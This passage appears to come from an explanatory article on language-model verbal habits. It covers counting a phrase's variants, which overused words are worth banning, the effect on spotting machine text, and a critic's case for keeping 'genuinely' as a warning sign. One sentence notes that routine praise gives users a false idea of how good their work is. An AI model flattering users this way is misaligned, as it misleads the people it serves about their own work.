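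A tester who measures a sentence pattern also needs to count all its variants. If Boggia had counted only "not X but Y", a model that switched to "not only X but Y" would have seemed to have lost the habit.

### Habits that can stay

Some habits do little harm to people who read only a little of a model's writing. If a phrase appears in 2.5% of a model's articles, someone who reads five of them a week will see it about once every two months, even if its overuse ratio is 100. It is more of a nuisance to an editor who reads hundreds. Similarly, a magazine that receives thousands of submissions has more reason to mind a favourite name than a parent who asks for one bedtime story.

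A stronger reason to remove a habit is that it misleads readers or makes a text harder to follow. Routine praise gives users a false idea of how good their work is, and stacked nouns make readers guess at the meaning. A word such as "shimmered" does neither, and a general ban would remove it even from stories where it fits. Paech and colleagues therefore recommend a weak ban by default, and their program lets developers exempt words.

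Removing verbal habits can also make model text harder to recognise, a risk that Paech and colleagues acknowledge. Teachers and editors who look for familiar phrases would lose some of their evidence, although such phrases never proved that a model wrote the text.

One critic of the constitution would leave "genuinely" in place for now. The critic argues that if training produced this habit by accident, it has probably produced others that are harder to see, and the word is a warning of them. An instruction or a sampling rule would hide the warning without changing what the model learned.
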